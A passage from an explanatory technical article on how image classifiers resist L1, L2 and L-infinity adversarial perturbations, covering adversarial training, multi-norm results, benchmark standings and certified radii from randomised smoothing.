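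A single cap for the whole picture also doesn't account for where the changes fall. The SparseFool results suggest that a moderate cap barely hinders the attack, since limiting each change to about 25 levels hardly increased the number of pixels it needed on 100 ImageNet photographs. But a change of 25 levels can be obvious in a clear sky. Croce and Hein found that an attack with one cap everywhere left visible marks when it altered 2.7% of the pixels. They then gave each pixel its own cap, based on how much the colour varied between it and its immediate horizontal and vertical neighbours. If the colour didn't vary in one of those directions, the pixel could not change at all, which protected flat areas and straight edges. Elsewhere, the attack could make a pixel lighter or darker but kept its colour roughly the same.

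With these local caps, the attack again altered 2.7% of the pixels, and Croce and Hein judged the changes imperceptible. The attack succeeded against standard models only 50% to 70% of the time, a larger drop than Shirian and colleagues' uniform caps caused.

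## Why can a model resist L2 attacks and fail against L1 attacks?

The standard CIFAR-10 budgets are 12 for L1 and 0.5 for L2, and each allows perturbations that the other excludes. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 spread evenly over the image has an L1 norm of 27.7, more than twice the L1 budget. A perturbation with an L1 norm of 12 concentrated in twelve coordinates has an L2 norm of 3.46, about seven times the L2 budget. A model can therefore resist every perturbation within the L2 budget and still fail on perturbations that are within the L1 budget but exceed the L2 budget.

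The number of coordinates a classifier relies on determines whether an L1 or L2 attack does more damage. Suppose the correct label scores 8 points higher than the next label, and this lead depends equally on 100 coordinates, each of which reduces it by 1 point if moved by the full range. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can move each coordinate by 0.05, which reduces the lead by 5 points and leaves the label unchanged. With an L1 budget of 12, the attacker can move each by 0.12, which reduces the lead by 12 points and changes the label. If the lead depended on 2,500 coordinates instead, the L2 attack would reduce it by 25 points and the L1 attack still by only 12. The two attacks do equal damage at 576 coordinates.

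The size of the L1 budget matters too. A perturbation's L1 size is never smaller than its L2 size, so a model that resists every L2 perturbation of up to 0.5 also resists every L1 perturbation of up to 0.5. But the usual L1 budget is 24 times as large, so this protection doesn't cover all of it.

### What adversarial training protects

The standard defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs an attack, keeps the original labels and adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. The aim is to

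minimise over θ the sum, over all training images, of max L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training maximizes the loss only over perturbations within one budget in one norm. The network never trains on perturbations outside that set, so it can keep relying on features that only those outside perturbations can change. Any protection against attacks in another norm comes from overlap between the two sets of perturbations, or from features that happen to resist both kinds of attack.

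Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against attacks in each of three norms separately and in all three together, then attacked each network in every norm. The table shows their 2019–2020 results for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images on which the network withstood every attack.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | L∞ 0.03 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | Union |
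|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, "max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, "avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained against L∞ attacks resisted L2 attacks almost as well as the one trained against L2 attacks. An L2 distortion of 0.5 spread evenly over the whole image changes each coordinate by about 2 levels, well within the L∞ limit. The L1 attacks make larger changes to fewer coordinates, and the L∞-trained network kept only 16.0% accuracy against them.

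The network trained against L1 attacks did badly even against L1 attacks. It held up reasonably well against the gradient-based attack that Maini and colleagues used in training, but failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

### Weak L1 attacks overstate robustness

Croce and Hein argued in 2021 that the L1 scores in such tests were too high, because the older attacks clipped pixels only after projecting and so left part of the budget unused. A test at a nominal L1 of 12 could in effect be a test at a smaller L1, and the attacks could not produce some of the allowed perturbations.

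One of their L2-trained models had a robust accuracy of 44.2% at an L1 budget of 8 and 26.9% at 12, a fall of about 4.3 points per unit of L1. At that rate, if an attack on the model left 2 of its 12 units unused, the measured robust accuracy would be roughly 9 points too high.

Croce and Hein tested twelve CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the L1 version of AutoAttack, which includes their own attack and one that needs no gradients.

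| Trained against | Models | L1 budget 8 | L1 budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 3 | 58.2–60.6% | 46.5–51.9% |
| L2 | 3 | 42.9–50.7% | 24.0–31.0% |
| L∞ | 5 | 16.0–30.1% | 4.9–16.9% |

Maini and colleagues' MSD model fell from its reported 53.0% accuracy under L1 attack to 46.5% when retested, and their "avg" model fell from 54.0% to 46.8%. The accuracy of one L∞ defence fell from a reported 59.63% to 7.6%. The pixel limits can't explain a gap that large, because the 2017 elastic-net attack alone reduces the same model's accuracy to 18.1%. The original test must have used a weak attack.

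Weak attacks also make L1 training less effective. Croce and Hein trained their L1 model with ten steps of their own attack per image and reached 60.3%, compared with 7.9% for Maini and colleagues' L1-trained network. They hypothesize that the older attack produces perturbations of nearly the same sparsity every time, so the network learns to resist only that kind.

### Do the norms conflict?

Tramèr and Boneh argued that part of the gap would remain even if a model were trained on every norm, and proved it for an artificial task. The model must tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each of d weak features has a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is much larger than η.

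When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak features averages +300 or −300, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attack of size 0.06 can shift every weak feature and move the sum from 300 to −300, but it can't reverse the strong feature. An L1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum only from 300 to 298. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack and fails against the L1 attack, while one that uses the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier based on these features can average fewer than 50% errors over the two attacks, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer.

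They cautioned that real data are much more complex than this task. On CIFAR-10, they found a milder conflict between resisting L∞ attacks and resisting L1 attacks, with budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and 7.84 for L1. Separate models for each attack reached 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attack and 66.2% under L1 attack. Without any conflict, a single model could in principle have withstood both attacks on 66.2% of images. The best single model they trained withstood both on 61.1%.

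Their theorem covers L1 against L∞ and other pairs of norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2, but not L1 against L2. Maini and colleagues' table also shows little sign of a conflict between L1 and L2, since the "avg" model was more accurate than the L2-trained one under both kinds of attack. The avg model did lose accuracy on unaltered images, and it was less accurate than the L∞-trained model under L∞ attacks. An L2-trained model's weakness against L1 attacks therefore seems to come more from a lack of training against them than from its resistance to L2 attacks.

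Robustness was harder to achieve on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh found that L∞ training produced first-layer units that ignore pixel values below a threshold, which works well on a test set where most pixels are black. An L1 or L2 attack can raise one black pixel above the threshold, but the gradient at that pixel is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient-based attack that this would help. Their networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholding and looked robust until they were tested with attacks that don't use gradients, which reduced accuracy to about 50%.

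### Training against several norms at once

The "max" and "avg" methods in the table come from Tramèr and Boneh. Both attack each training image once per norm. "Max" trains on the attacked image with the highest loss, and "avg" trains on all of them. Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent (MSD) combines the norms inside a single attack. At each step it tries a move in each norm, projects each result onto that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss, so a perturbation can begin as an L∞ change and finish as an L1 change.

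Leaving L2 out altogether may also work. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) proposes training only on L1 and L∞, whenever resistance to both should imply resistance at the L2 budget. The idea builds on a theorem in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019). For a linear score without pixel limits, the argument is short. Let m be the correct label's lead and g the gradient of that lead. If the classifier resists L1 attacks up to ε₁ and L∞ attacks up to ε∞, then

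ε₁ · maxᵢ|gᵢ| ≤ m and ε∞ · Σᵢ|gᵢ| ≤ m.

The sum of the squares gᵢ² is at most the largest |gᵢ| times the sum of all the |gᵢ|, so ‖g‖₂ ≤ m/√(ε₁ε∞). An L2 attack therefore needs a budget of at least √(ε₁ε∞) to remove the lead. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, that is 0.61, which is above 0.5.

Without linearity, the guarantee holds only up to an L2 of about 0.22. A slightly larger perturbation can lie outside both sets if it changes one coordinate by a little more than 8 levels and all the others by about one. The usual L2 budget lies between the two figures, so the shortcut depends on how close to linear the network is around each image.

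A model that resists attacks in each norm separately may also be less robust to attacks that mix norms. Tramèr and Boneh built an attack that splits its distortion budget between L∞ and L1, for example using half of each, and it lowered their best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tran and colleagues let different pixels follow different norms, with a full budget for each group of pixels. On three ImageNet models, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points more than the L∞ version of AutoAttack did, though some of that difference must come from the larger total budget.

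### Standings in 2025 and 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model is still first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ attacks. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%, about 8 points above that of the leader in late 2020, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%. None of the ranked entries is newer than 2024. A model's rank can depend on the attack used to test it. MeanSparse, now second, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack adapted to the method lowered its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

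RobustBench's separate L2 ranking is a much easier test. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.8 to 7.8 points compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. The L2 ranking was the only one in which some robust models matched or beat the ordinary reference model.

A high place in either ranking is little evidence of robustness to L1 attacks. A model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has 59.53% accuracy on RobustBench's L∞ ranking but only 8.3% under Croce and Hein's L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms and found that accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below the L∞ figure. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1. The average gap is less than half the 2019 model's 51 points, so *Auto-ART*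 may have used a weaker L1 attack or a smaller perturbation budget, or some of its ten models may have been trained differently.

The newest multi-norm results are still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses among them for each image. Its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84%. Its accuracy under L1 attack alone is 28.40% on CIFAR-100. Tramèr and Boneh warned that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither, so these figures depend on how well the attacks exploited the step that chooses the network. On CIFAR-10, *S2O* claims the best union accuracy for both sets of perturbation budgets it uses.

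Union figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "Union" as the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies, which leaves out L1. A model with 50% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 70% under L2 attacks would score 60% by that definition, although at most 50% of the images can have withstood both attacks.

### Certified radii

All these scores are upper limits on robustness. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation smaller than a certain size, called the radius, can change the label the model assigns to a given image.

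Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the image thousands of times, runs the original classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the winning label appears with probability p. The label can't change for any perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · z(p),

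where z(p) is, as in the formula for d′, the bell-curve point with a share p below it. With σ = 0.25, or 64 levels, and p = 0.977, z is 2 and the radius is 0.5.

The perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the copies that get another label lie beyond a flat boundary, z(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The winning label keeps its majority until the centre crosses that boundary. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the certificate limits only the straight-line distance the centre moves, which is the L2 size of the perturbation.

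For L1, Laplace noise is the natural choice. Its density falls off as exp(−|v|/λ) in each coordinate, where v is the noise value and λ sets the spread. Shifting the image by δ can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ). The other labels start with a combined probability of 1 − p and need to reach one half, so the label is safe for any perturbation with

‖δ‖₁ < λ · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

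Laplace noise with the same standard deviation of 0.25 has λ = 0.177, and p = 0.977 gives an L1 radius of 0.54. The Gaussian certificate of 0.5 in L2 also covers every L1 perturbation of up to 0.5, so Laplace noise increases the L1 radius only slightly at this noise level.

Neither radius comes close to the L1 budget of 12 that attackers use on CIFAR-10. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, which shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993. A Laplace certificate at 12 would still need noise with a standard deviation of 1.9, nearly twice the distance from black to white. The Gaussian one would need an L2 radius of 3.46, the largest L2 that the pixel limits allow at that L1, and therefore a σ of 0.91. Few pictures would be recognisable under either. (Certificates exist for other measures too, including the norms with p below 1 in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for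 Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022).)

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those that no known attack would find. It applies only to one image and to the smoothed classifier, and sampling error gives it a small chance of being wrong. It doesn't establish that the label is correct, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

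Neither formula depends on the picture's content or on a viewer. An L2 radius of 0.5 allows seven times as much RMS change on a CIFAR-10 image as on a 224-by-224 photograph. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the median participant did not notice the macaw photograph's shift towards mid-grey until it reached about 35 times that radius.

### Claims about imperceptible changes

High robust accuracy at an L2 of 0.5 does not show that a model is "robust to imperceptible changes", because the test leaves out harmless-looking changes such as the macaw shift. A sparser example is changing 400 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by just under 8 levels each, which gives an L2 of 0.6. Many people would probably miss that change in a textured picture, but it exceeds the L2 budget.

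A low score against L1 attacks doesn't refute the claim either, because an L1 change of 12 can turn four black pixels white. Tran and colleagues judged the images from AutoAttack's L1 version to be obviously altered on CIFAR, but much less so on ImageNet. Some of the L1 attacks that worked against adversarially trained models in tests by Shirian and colleagues also failed once they capped the change to each coordinate. To refute the claim, a tester has to find perturbations that fool the model and check that people can't see them.

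To show that a model resists changes people can't see, a test would have to include those changes, whatever their norm. Until someone defines that set of changes, researchers can claim only the robustness they tested, such as "71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 of 0.5, on 32-by-32 images with pixel values from 0 to 1".
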